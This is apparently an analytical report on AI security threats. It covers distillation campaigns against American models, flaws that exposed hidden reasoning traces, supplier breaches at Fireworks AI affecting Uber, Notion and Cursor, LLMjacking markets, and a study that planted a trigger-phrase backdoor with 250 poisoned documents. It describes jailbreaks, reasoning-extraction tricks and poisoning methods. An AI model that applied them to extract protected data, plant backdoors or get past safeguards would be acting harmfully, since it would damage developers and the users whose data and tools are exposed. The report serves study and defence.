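To build the framework, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted experts (including at a workshop on AI security), reviewed selected published work, and identified what existing guidance left out. They then described an example set of defences for each level. The framework describes what informed people think would work, not attacks that companies have stopped.

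Experts may emphasize people over computers partly because insider thefts are more likely to become known. An employee who copies files under his own account leaves a trail that investigators can follow, as they did with Ding. When a state secretly reads a researcher's messages, the theft may never reach court, so known cases may overstate the share of thefts that insiders commit. The experts' view is still plausible, because it also rests on the fact that staff must know an insight to use it.

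RAND describes what would probably be necessary to keep a given insight from a given class of attacker, but leaves companies to judge which insights are worth protecting and how strictly. That judgement is difficult because an insight can lose its value quickly. If rivals are likely to discover a technique themselves within months, a company gains little by restricting its researchers for years to keep it secret.

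## How much of a model can be copied through ordinary use?

A rival can copy some of a model's abilities by training its own model on the original's answers, without obtaining the weights, code or design. How much ability is transferred through this process, called distillation, depends on which questions the rival asks, how much of the original's output it can see, and how good its own model already is. In 2026, US companies and officials accused Chinese developers of distilling American models through millions of exchanges. They published a good deal about the accounts and techniques, but there is no public measurement of how much the Chinese models improved as a result.

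### From questions to a second model

Engineers call the model that supplies the answers the teacher and the model that learns from them the student. Distillation usually goes like this:

1. The student's developer chooses the abilities it wants, such as writing code, and prepares questions that exercise them.
2. It sends the questions to the teacher and stores the answers. If it can, it also stores the reasoning traces, the intermediate steps that the teacher writes on its way to an answer.
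3. It trains the student to give the same answers to the same questions. The student has normally learned from ordinary text already, so this stage refines a working model.
4. It may continue with reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts tasks and receives a score for each attempt. The teacher can set the tasks or award the scores.

Sokhansanj (2026) notes in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that developers now use "distillation" for all copying of this kind. Traditionally, the term often referred to a narrower set of methods that required more information from the teacher, the model being copied, than an outsider normally gets.

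### What an outsider misses

At each point in an answer, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and then picks one. In traditional distillation the student learns from all of these probabilities. Training reduces the gap between the two models, which engineers measure as follows:

full loss = Σ p(v) × log [ p(v) / q(v) ]

Here p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student, respectively, give to token v, and Σ sums over the whole vocabulary. Training averages this loss over every position in every answer. The loss reaches zero only when the student's probabilities match the teacher's exactly.

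An outsider usually sees only the token that the teacher picked, w. The student then has a weaker objective, which is to make that one token more likely:

text loss = −log q(w)

Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia, and the teacher gives "Canberra" a probability of 90 percent, "Sydney" 8 percent and "Melbourne" 2 percent. If the teacher shares its full probabilities, one query gives the student all three figures. If it returns only text, one query will probably show "Canberra" and reveal nothing about the alternatives, but an outsider who asked a thousand times would see "Sydney" about 80 times and could estimate the figures. Over many samples, the average loss computed from text differs from the loss computed from the full probabilities only by a constant, so training on text leads towards the same student but takes more queries. Nobody can ask every possible question, so the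 student will resemble the teacher most closely in the areas the questions covered.

Full probabilities could also reveal a small part of the model exactly. In its last step, a language model multiplies an internal list of perhaps 5,000 numbers by a fixed table of weights to produce scores for perhaps 100,000 tokens, so the scores can vary in only 5,000 independent ways. Someone with enough complete sets of scores could work out the length of the list and reconstruct the table, apart from the choice of coordinates. They would then have some of the model's actual weights, but only 500 million of them, about 0.05 percent of a model with 1.05 trillion parameters. In July 2026, Sokhansanj saw no evidence that the accused companies could obtain full probabilities.

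### The flaw that exposed hidden reasoning

Reasoning traces are more useful for distillation than final answers because they include the approaches the teacher model tried and abandoned, and the mistakes it corrected. Leading developers therefore hide the raw traces and show users only a summary or the answer. In August 2026, researchers from the University of Tübingen, the Max Planck Institute, MATS Research and the security company Snyk reported that they had recovered hidden traces from models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. According to The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?*, they also warned that the weakness could expose users' passwords and API keys. The three companies changed their systems after the researchers alerted them.

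Even after OpenAI's repair, Xint, a company that uses AI to look for software flaws, could still move hidden reasoning from one OpenAI model to another and then read it. Xint discovered the flaw in August, OpenAI fixed it on 23 October, and Xint published its findings three days later, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*. OpenAI paid a $6,000 reward. Xint recovered reasoning from GPT-5.6 Sol at every setting it tested, but did not report training a model on it. Someone distilling the model could therefore have obtained richer data, but the finding doesn't show how much a student model would have gained.

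An ordinary account was enough both to collect the model's answers and to recover its hidden reasoning. Recovering the reasoning is much closer to a breach, because the customer obtains information that the company deliberately withholds.

### Sixteen million exchanges with Claude

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and said the companies had used resellers to get around this.

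| Company | Exchanges | What it allegedly sought | How Anthropic linked the traffic to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies to political questions that would pass Chinese censorship | Request data that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, computer vision, use of software tools | Request data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
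| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of software tools | Request data, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts average only about 670 per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so counting each account's queries would miss such a campaign. Anthropic looked for signs of coordination, such as tens of thousands of variations on one prompt, accounts with the same payment methods, and traffic that rose and fell together. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with other customers' requests. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

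The post describes this evidence but includes no logs or account records that outsiders could check. Anthropic said that other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms in some cases. Anthropic had an interest in the conclusion, because it competes with the three companies and argued that the campaigns strengthened the case for restricting chip exports to China. The attribution is still plausible, because request data is unlikely to point to particular employees by coincidence. The volumes are harder to judge. Professors, students, programmers and hobbyists in China also use resellers to reach American models, according to the legal and security site Lawfare. A count that included their questions with the distillers' would be too high.

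OpenAI and Google also reported attempts to copy their models in February. Google's case involved 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to a separate Lawfare commentary. Anthropic later accused the Chinese technology group Alibaba of a larger campaign against Claude, with more than 28.8 million exchanges through roughly 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Running 29 Million Fake Queries to Clone Claude*. That averages about 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 per account.

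### The White House takes up the accusation

On 23 April the US government made the same charge. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He wrote of "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get past a model's restrictions, as quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*.

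Using proxy accounts and jailbreaks to copy a model does not require breaking into a network, although the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) described foreigners "cracking into" American networks. The same article reports that Kratsios conceded the copies do not reproduce the full capabilities of the originals. He said the foreign companies produce similar models, sell them for less and can remove safety protections.

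The memo's proof was the government's word that it "has information indicating" the campaigns, as quoted in PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander". Soon afterwards the State Department sent a cable naming DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*.

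### Did Moonshot distil Claude to make Kimi K3?

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July. Six days later, Kratsios wrote on X that the government had "information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop K3, according to NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*. Fable was then one of Anthropic's newest models. Kratsios said Moonshot had built an internal platform for switching quickly between ways of accessing American models. He did not publish his evidence, according to Exame's *Casa Branca acusa chinesa do Kimi K3 de burlar sanções* (2026).

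Hamit (2026) reports in *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* that industry experts questioned whether Fable could have been the main source of K3's abilities, because the two models came out so close together. A pseudonymous commentator quoted by NDTV said Moonshot was already testing K3 internally by April or May, too early for Fable to have helped. That claim is unconfirmed, and even if it is right, Moonshot could have used Fable in the last stage of training or distilled earlier versions of Claude. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that other researchers pointed to the lack of evidence, and some highlighted K3's technical innovations.

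Users shared a screenshot in which K3 introduced itself as Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found in a statistical analysis that K3 did so in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. This suggests that K3's training data contained text by or about Claude. But people post Claude's answers all over the web, so a developer could pick up such text without querying Claude.

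The August study of hidden reasoning provided a better test. The researchers gave open-weight models 90 questions along with the first few words of a hidden trace from an American model, then compared what the open models wrote next with the rest of the trace. For certain prompts, K3's continuations were strikingly similar to the traces of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Two other open-weight models, one from DeepSeek and one from the US company Thinking Machines, showed no such similarity to Claude Opus, which makes it less likely that all capable models simply reason in the same style. But the researchers wrote that their work "cannot causally establish distillation", and K3 could have learned the style from traces that someone else collected. The result also concerns Opus and GPT-5.6 Sol, not Fable, which Kratsios had named.

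Both American companies have since accused Moonshot of trying to obtain hidden reasoning. OpenAI said that it recorded 16,000 extraction requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and later found related activity by more than 15,000 users. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, OpenAI attributed a core cluster to people associated with Moonshot but did not know whether everyone involved worked together. The operators broke no encryption and entered no database, and OpenAI did not say how many of the requests succeeded. Moonshot had already unveiled K3 by then, so the July requests are not evidence of how it made the model.

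Anthropic made a more direct accusation in September, saying that Moonshot had induced Claude to write out full reasoning traces from earlier sessions. It also said that over ten days Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. Moonshot had denied in July that it created K3 through distillation.

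Together, this evidence makes it likely that Moonshot collected Claude's outputs on a large scale. The narrower claim, that Fable made an important contribution to K3, depends on information the US government has not released.

### Six companies in one advisory

On 8 September the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a joint advisory on distillation. The agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens through millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. They called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. The table summarises the accusations.

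| Company | American models it allegedly queried | What it allegedly wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, since late 2024 | Reasoning, legal work, use of software tools |
| Moonshot AI | 18 models, including Fable 5 and GPT-4o, since mid-2025 | Coding, mathematics, computer vision |
| Alibaba | Claude and GPT-5, in late 2025 | Customer service and multi-step office tasks |
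| MiniMax | Claude and Gemini | Reasoning traces and data for reinforcement learning |
| StepFun | Claude and GPT-5, in late 2025 and early 2026 | Reasoning and coding |
| Z.AI | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, by mid-2026 | Step-by-step reasoning |

The advisory is much more detailed than the April memo. It names the models and describes how companies allegedly pooled accounts, removed identifying data from requests and switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one. The American companies can check these details against their own records, but outsiders cannot.

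U.S. agencies link DeepSeek's alleged distillation campaign to two of its models, R1 and V3, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The American models that DeepSeek is accused of distilling include GPT-5, which OpenAI released seven months after R1 first appeared in January 2025. GPT-5 therefore cannot have helped to train the original R1, although it could have contributed to later versions of DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek is also accused of distilling variants of GPT-4, which were available early enough to have helped train the original R1.

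The agencies also called DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million for V3 misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation. The objection is fair if the distillation took place, but SecureWorld points out that the agencies offered no independent estimate of the true cost.

The agencies' only statement about the Chinese state's role was that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* stresses that being aware of the campaigns is different from directing them. SecureWorld adds that the agencies present this awareness as an inference and give no direct evidence of state coordination.

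None of the six companies responded to The Next Web's requests for comment. China's commerce ministry rejected the allegations on 9 September as lacking any factual or legal basis, and described distillation as a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The US agencies accept that distillation is legitimate in itself, but object to the fraudulent accounts, the evasion of controls and the scale.

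In October The Information reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models. Its sources were anonymous, and no public technical records confirm the claim, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*.

### How much ability passes to the student?

Researchers have repeatedly shown that a small model reasons better after training on a larger model's reasoning. It is far less clear how much this helps a company whose model is already close to the frontier. Anthropic says the Chinese developers' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models, but its February post contains no measurement of this.

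The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much of a model has been copied. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who works on open models, writes on his site Interconnects that a teacher model's outputs can unexpectedly make a student model worse. Working out which outputs help is a research problem. The totals are also small compared with the text on which developers first train a large model, commonly ten trillion tokens or more. If each of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges produced 1,000 tokens, the campaign yielded 13 billion, about a thousandth of that. This is too little to replace the initial training, but it could matter in the later stages, where developers use far less data and choose it more carefully.

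Chinese developers may struggle to get good data of this kind in other ways. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* reports that researchers at one Chinese company said they had tried local data suppliers and found the quality so poor that it wasted their time. Distillation may save such a company years of work on data without accounting for the rest of its model's abilities.

Sokhansanj questions how much distillation matters, because DeepSeek makes some of China's most powerful models but had far fewer exchanges with Claude than Moonshot or MiniMax did. This would be good evidence that distillation matters little if DeepSeek had drawn only on Claude. However, the September advisory alleges that DeepSeek also drew on GPT, Gemini and Grok, so its 150,000 exchanges with Claude may be a small part of its total.

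In November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* described a more controlled comparison, though it answers a narrower question. In this internal study, OpenAI trained two copies of the same student model on a teacher model's work on coding and defensive cybersecurity. One copy received the teacher's exact reasoning, and the other received the answers, tool use and reasoning summaries that a normal user sees.

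After the first round of training, the student with the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests. According to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, after both students went through reinforcement learning, that student led only when it could use the largest amount of computation OpenAI tested, and the other student did better with less. OpenAI concluded that protecting the reasoning may limit the transfer of dangerous cyber skills. The mixed result supports only a cautious version of that claim. Because both students learned from the teacher, the study measures what hidden reasoning adds to distillation and provides little evidence of how much a student gains from distillation as a whole.

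Anthropic and OpenAI also worry that distillation can copy a model's skills without its safeguards. A teacher model may refuse to help with a cyberattack, and separate filters may block the request before the teacher answers. A student model trained on the teacher's useful answers can learn the skill without learning to refuse, and the filters stay with the original developer. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* argues for sanctions partly on these grounds, but acknowledges that outsiders can't easily measure how much ability a campaign transfers. Sokhansanj wants the US government to study whether distillation removes safeguards and whether existing open-weight models already offer the same dangerous abilities.

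Developers have made distillation harder. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic said early evidence showed its new safeguards had cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99 percent. OpenAI tested attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request and reported that the success rate fell from 54 percent against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards to 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra. For attempts to recover reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 percent, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. Both companies measured their own defences, and neither company's figures cover distillers who need only the model's ordinary answers.

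The US agencies also recommended secretly giving suspected distillers subtly worse answers. This could spoil a student model's training data, but a company that mistakes an honest customer for a distiller would be secretly selling that customer a worse product. Such mistakes are possible because large businesses can show the same patterns of heavy, repetitive use as distillers.

### Is it theft?

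Under current US law, breaking a provider's terms of service is usually a breach of contract, and Sokhansanj argues that distillation itself is not theft because the distiller never obtains the weights or source code. Copyright does not apply, because an AI system cannot be an author and the distiller copies none of the developer's software. Patent law does not apply either, because learning from a model's answers does not copy a patented method.

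Trade secret law offers developers a somewhat better argument. It protects information that a company makes reasonable efforts to keep secret, as Google did with the files that Linwei Ding copied, but a model's ordinary answers are available to anyone with an account. The closest precedent is *Compulife Software Inc. v. Newman*, in which an appeals court allowed a trade secret claim over the mass collection of life insurance quotes from a public website. However, the defendant in that case had allegedly acquired enough of a proprietary database to become a competitive threat, and the case also involved allegations of copied software code.

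Sokhansanj wrote in July that the analysis would change if distillers could obtain full private reasoning, and that there was no evidence of this. The August study and Xint's discovery have since shown that outsiders could obtain it, and Anthropic says Moonshot did. A developer that encrypts its models' reasoning has a much stronger claim to be keeping a secret than one that sells answers. But Just Security calls it a novel question whether extracted outputs can count as trade secrets.

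Distillers may be easier to prosecute for how they gain access. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, forbids access to a computer without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not break this law merely by using legitimate access for an improper purpose. A paying customer who trains a rival model therefore probably does not violate the Act, but someone who returns under a false identity after the provider has cut them off might. Sokhansanj cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld convictions of people who used others' credentials to extract protected records from a public website.

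The moral charge could also be made against American companies. Elon Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that his company xAI had done at least some distillation of OpenAI's models, and that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies". American developers also face lawsuits from artists, authors and news organisations who say the companies trained models on their work without permission. Those complaints make it difficult for the developers to argue that learning from someone else's output is theft in itself, though they do not excuse the use of fraudulent accounts.

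## What has been exposed when AI suppliers were breached?

Breaches of AI suppliers have exposed users' conversations, programmers' work, driving licence details, billing records and incomplete models. They have also exposed keys and passwords, which can give attackers access to other systems. Someone who steals a key uses a real customer's account, and that customer is billed, whereas someone distilling a model usually opens an account under a false name.

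The best-documented example is Fireworks AI, a California company that runs open-weight models for more than 10,000 customers. Intruders got into its systems twice in October 2026. The ride-hailing company Uber, the workplace software company Notion and the coding-tool company Cursor have each traced a loss of data to Fireworks.

### Two ways into Fireworks

On 6 October, Fireworks discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. The intruder had used them to reach environment variables, which are settings that programs read when they run. Customers had stored API keys and other secrets in these variables for evaluation jobs, which test how well a model performs. The company has not said how the intruder obtained the credentials (David, *Fireworks AI Breach*, 2026).

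The second intrusion began on 23 October, when attackers breached a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The next day, they used that provider to reach the development machines and ran an unauthorised workload, which exposed more customer data, according to Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026). Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story, cites a person familiar with the matter who said the breach included tens of thousands of files, some of which contained customer data.

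Fireworks' customers lost data, and one of Fireworks' own suppliers had also been breached. Replacing the stolen credentials after 6 October might not have prevented the second intrusion, because it came through machines that another company ran.

### How Fireworks' account changed

Fireworks published its first bulletin on 9 October. It published a longer list of losses on 9 November, after hiring investigators from Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The table compares the two, using TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* and a Chinese summary by 杨 (2026), *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*.

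| Type of data | 9 October | 9 November |
|---|---|---|
| Stored secrets | Intruder reached them in a limited number of accounts | Further secrets lost in a limited set of accounts |
| Account and billing records | No loss reported | Intruder reached addresses, invoices and balances; Fireworks holds no card numbers |
| Customers' datasets | No evidence of access | Lost in a limited set of accounts |
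| Customers' models | No evidence of access | Incomplete weights lost in a limited set of accounts |
| Live requests to models and their answers | No evidence of access | Still no evidence of access |

In its October bulletin, Fireworks also said there was no evidence that anyone had accessed personal information. But the same day, Fireworks told Uber that intruders had used its credentials to access Uber's data. By 13 October, Uber had established that the data included drivers' personal details, according to Gil's *Hackers Stole Thousands of Uber Drivers’ Data Through an AI Startup*. Fireworks did not revise its public account for another four weeks.

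The bulletin may still have been accurate about Fireworks' own storage. According to David, the drivers' data was in a cloud environment that Uber had built for Fireworks to use. A supplier that searches only its own machines can miss losses from customers' systems that it has access to. "No evidence" is also weak reassurance three days into an investigation, when there has been little time to look.

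Fireworks' phrase "incomplete models" could mean partial copies or models that were still in training. Either way, the loss was probably much smaller than if a frontier model had been stolen. Fireworks specialises in open-weight models, so a thief would mainly gain whatever a customer had added through further training, which could still be valuable if the training used private data.

### Uber's drivers and Notion's conversations

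The intruder read Uber's data on 7 October, a day after Fireworks discovered the misuse and began to contain it. Uber's alerts never went off, according to David, probably because the credentials were valid and the activity looked like a supplier's normal work. Uber cut its data connections with Fireworks as soon as it heard about the breach on 9 October.

State notices list at least 7,870 people affected by the Uber breach: 3,430 in South Carolina, 2,567 in Massachusetts and 1,873 in Rhode Island. Uber also notified drivers in California but gave no figure, according to Whittaker's *Uber confirms hackers stole thousands of drivers’ license information in data breach*. The business site Inc. Russia puts the total at almost 150,000, which cannot be confirmed or ruled out from the state counts, and says the data included names, addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers. Uber said it had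 found no misuse of the data and offered drivers free credit monitoring.

Fireworks did not contact Notion about the breach until the evening of 2 November, nine days after the second intrusion. Notion's developers at first believed that only synthetic test data was involved. Notion disconnected from Fireworks the next morning and deleted its files there. On 6 November Fireworks warned that real customer records might have leaked, and by 8 November Notion had confirmed that these records included conversations with its AI assistant, according to UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack*.

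The breach affected fewer than 1 percent of Notion's workspaces. Most of the records did not contain the user's name or a workspace number, but they contained everything the user had typed, including any passwords or client names.

By default, Fireworks does not keep the requests and answers that pass through its model-running service. This did not protect the Notion conversations, which came from Insights, a feature that shows companies how their staff use AI. Notion used Fireworks to sort conversations for Insights and apparently stored them with Fireworks as files. Customers who ask only whether a supplier keeps live requests may therefore overlook other copies of the same text.

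### How a read-only key led to tampered software

Cursor's breach went further because the stolen data contained more keys. Cursor had given Fireworks a read-only access key to a storage area that held records of coding agents' work, mostly from 2025. According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, Fireworks exposed the key and an attacker used it to copy the records.

These records came from users who had not turned on Cursor's Privacy Mode, so Cursor was allowed to train models on the records. They covered fewer than 0.05 percent of users, and a small number of the records contained credentials that Cursor had failed to remove. The attacker used those credentials to enter some of Cursor's business software and reached archived source code, customer support messages, summaries of some coding conversations, and passwords that users had sent to the support team.

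On 29 October the attacker used another stolen credential to place malicious copies of an extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, where Cursor's users would download them. The copies were available for about 11 hours and reached at most 5,000 users. They tried to collect details about each user's computer and give the attacker remote access to it. Cursor said a key step would have failed on most machines because it needed administrator rights, according to CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*.

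The incident began as a loss of confidentiality but had become a loss of integrity. It also affected availability, because Cursor took its extension marketplace offline and temporarily disabled other services while it investigated. Cursor said that the attacker never reached its main application, its production systems or its customers' code repositories. It last saw the attacker on 1 November, when it blocked an attempt.

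Cursor's notice reports that small percentages of customers lost data, but those figures are a poor guide to how far the attacker could get, because one working key in a large collection of old records can be enough to enter the next system. Uber, Notion and Cursor all point to Fireworks, but David notes that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three losses.

### The market for stolen AI access

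Fireworks blames a criminal group that sells stolen access to language models. Security researchers use the term LLMjacking for when criminals run models on a victim's account, either for their own use or for paying customers. The name comes from cryptojacking, in which intruders secretly use other people's computers to produce cryptocurrency. LLMjacking can run up a huge bill within hours, while cryptojacking drains a victim's resources slowly.

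Google's threat researchers and Mandiant, its incident-response business, described the trade in stolen AI access in November 2026. In the cases they saw, charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day, and some organisations' bills reached $1 million before the attackers lost access. The victims were in finance, retail, technology and transport, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026).

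Some groups specialise in breaking in, while others collect the stolen access and resell it. One reseller, Jet Night, offers unlimited use of what it says are the most advanced models for about $60 a month, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. Google's researchers believe Jet Night can make a profit only by using stolen keys.

One supplier of keys to Jet Night made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, which cost the victim nearly $1 million. Jet Night would have to sell around 16,000 monthly subscriptions to take in that much. The reseller can profit while charging a small fraction of what the victim is billed, because it has almost no costs. A victim's bill is therefore a poor measure of how much the thieves earned.

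Wiz, a cloud security company, traced how criminals used two stolen keys. In both cases, someone tested the key within 30 minutes of the theft, but heavy use began days later, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026).

| | First key | Second key |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy use began | On the fourth day | After seven days |
| Duration of heavy use | 30 hours | 13 hours |
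| Calls attempted | About 800,000 | About 1.7 million |
| Calls that succeeded | About 90 percent | More than 1 million |

Together, the two cases cost more than $100,000 at list prices, or roughly 6 cents per successful call. The calls in the Jet Night case cost nearly $2 each. The difference presumably reflects more expensive models or longer requests, so a spending limit would protect a customer better than a limit on the number of calls.

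Victims can use the delay to limit the damage. In both cases, a company that learned of the theft within three days could have cancelled the key before nearly all of the charges. Fireworks warned Uber within three days of discovering the misuse, but its warning to Notion would have come too late if the data had included a key.

Fireworks was one of many targets. Wiz counted at least 14 platforms for building or hosting AI applications that reported security incidents between October and early November. One, Zeabur, announced that it would close as a result. Another, Northflank, told customers to assume that intruders had seen all their environment variables and to replace every credential. Wiz found no shared software flaw and too little evidence to blame one group for all the intrusions. Several groups may each have noticed that these platforms store many customers' keys in one place.

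Resale also makes it harder for AI developers to know who uses their models. A request made with a stolen key appears to come from the victim, whose account may have a long history of legitimate use. For $60 a month, someone could get access even if the developer has banned them or does not sell access in their country. The published accounts of the Fireworks breaches do not connect its customers' keys to distillation, but distillers could buy access in the same market.

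### Losses through other suppliers

An earlier breach at one of OpenAI's suppliers exposed no keys. The supplier, Mixpanel, provided analytics on how developers used the website for OpenAI's API. On 9 November 2025, Mixpanel discovered that an attacker had entered its systems and exported a dataset with developers' names, email addresses, approximate locations and browser details. ITPro's *OpenAI hailed for ‘swift move’ in terminating Mixpanel ties after data breach* reports that the dataset did not include passwords, payment details or government identity documents.

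OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and said it had found no evidence of any effect outside Mixpanel's systems. Cursor could not say the same about Fireworks. The two cases differ mainly in what the stolen files contained. An email address can help someone write a convincing fraudulent message, but it doesn't give access to an account by itself.

The breach of Mercor, which supplies training data to AI companies, may have had more serious consequences, because it reportedly helped the Discord users who gained access to Claude Mythos Preview. Such contractors can hold material from several competing developers, so one breach could expose the plans of all of them.

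Shared software creates a similar risk. Google's researchers found that one attacker exploited a flaw in LiteLLM, a program that companies use to pass requests to different AI models. Such a program can hold keys for several providers, so an intruder who controls it may be able to run up charges with all of them.

### Is there evidence of state involvement?

There is no public evidence that a state was involved in any of these supplier breaches. The evidence for a criminal motive is strongest in the first Fireworks breach, which the company attributes to a financially motivated group. It is weaker for the second. Claims Journal reports that Fireworks gave no information about who was responsible, and Whittaker reports that no known group has claimed the theft.

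TechRadar describes UNC6993, one of the groups in Google's research, as a Chinese actor. Even if that is correct, a criminal's nationality does not show that a government directed or benefited from the crime. Google's research covers attacks on many organisations, and TechRadar's description of the group does not show who breached Fireworks.

Public accounts of the Mixpanel breach do not identify the attacker or establish a motive, so the breach is not evidence of either crime for profit or espionage. The motive behind the Mercor breach is also unclear, because what the Discord users did with the details does not show why someone stole them. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, in which autonomous AI agents reached internal datasets and credentials, does not fit either explanation well. The 2024 SugarGh0st phishing campaign is better evidence of possible state interest, because the technical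 information the attackers apparently sought is hard to resell.

### What a foreign intelligence service could use

A foreign intelligence service could still use much of the data that criminals took. Its value would depend on whose data it was and how easily the service could combine it with other records.

Conversations with an AI system can reveal what people are working on before they tell anyone else. An engineer may describe a fault that nobody has repaired, or an official may paste in a draft to have it shortened. Removing names only partly protects people, because the text may still mention a project, an employer or a colleague. Most of the stolen Notion conversations would probably not interest a spy, but a language model could search a large collection for the few that would.

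Records of coding agents are more technical and can show how a company's software is built, which parts are causing trouble and what security measures protect it. According to Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers’ personal information*, the Fireworks intruders also reached the names, descriptions and creation dates of customers' resources on the platform. An outsider might learn from these that a company was building a particular kind of model and when it had started.

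Training data would be most useful to a state that wants to help its own AI companies. It shows which abilities a developer is trying to improve, and a rival can train on the examples directly. Developers often pay experts to write and check these examples, so a thief would also avoid that expense. Stealing the data would be a more direct gain than distilling a finished model.

Identity records and contact lists help an intelligence service choose and approach people. The Mixpanel data would give it the names, email addresses and rough locations of people who build software with OpenAI's models. Someone could use these details to write phishing emails like those in the SugarGh0st campaign. Driving licence details could help confirm a person's identity or home address, although Uber drivers as a group are not an obvious intelligence target.

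Keys are the most immediately useful stolen data, because thieves can use them to get into other organisations, as happened at Cursor. But keys stop working once the owner cancels them, and a victim can replace them in minutes. Victims cannot take back conversations, dates of birth or training examples, and a foreign service could keep these for years before finding a use for them.

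## Has anyone corrupted a deployed model or its training data?

The supplier breaches mostly exposed information. Attackers can also change what a model does (a loss of integrity). Researchers have planted hidden behaviour in models by adding a few hundred documents to the training data. Outside the laboratory, people have used text posted online to get chatbots to give bad answers, but no public case proves that an outsider planted a backdoor in a widely used model through its training data.

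The least disputed case of outsiders corrupting a deployed chatbot dates from 2016, when users of Microsoft's chatbot Tay got it to produce racist remarks and Holocaust denial. An engineer at the security company Rapid7 called this a result of data poisoning, according to The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*. Tay's corruption was obvious, unlike a backdoor, which is meant to stay hidden.

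### How 250 documents planted a backdoor

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the earlier assumption that an attacker must control a fixed share of a model's training data, such as 0.1 percent. Under that assumption, attackers would need more poisoned documents for larger models, which train on more text. The team, which included the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's training data to teach it to produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a trigger phrase.

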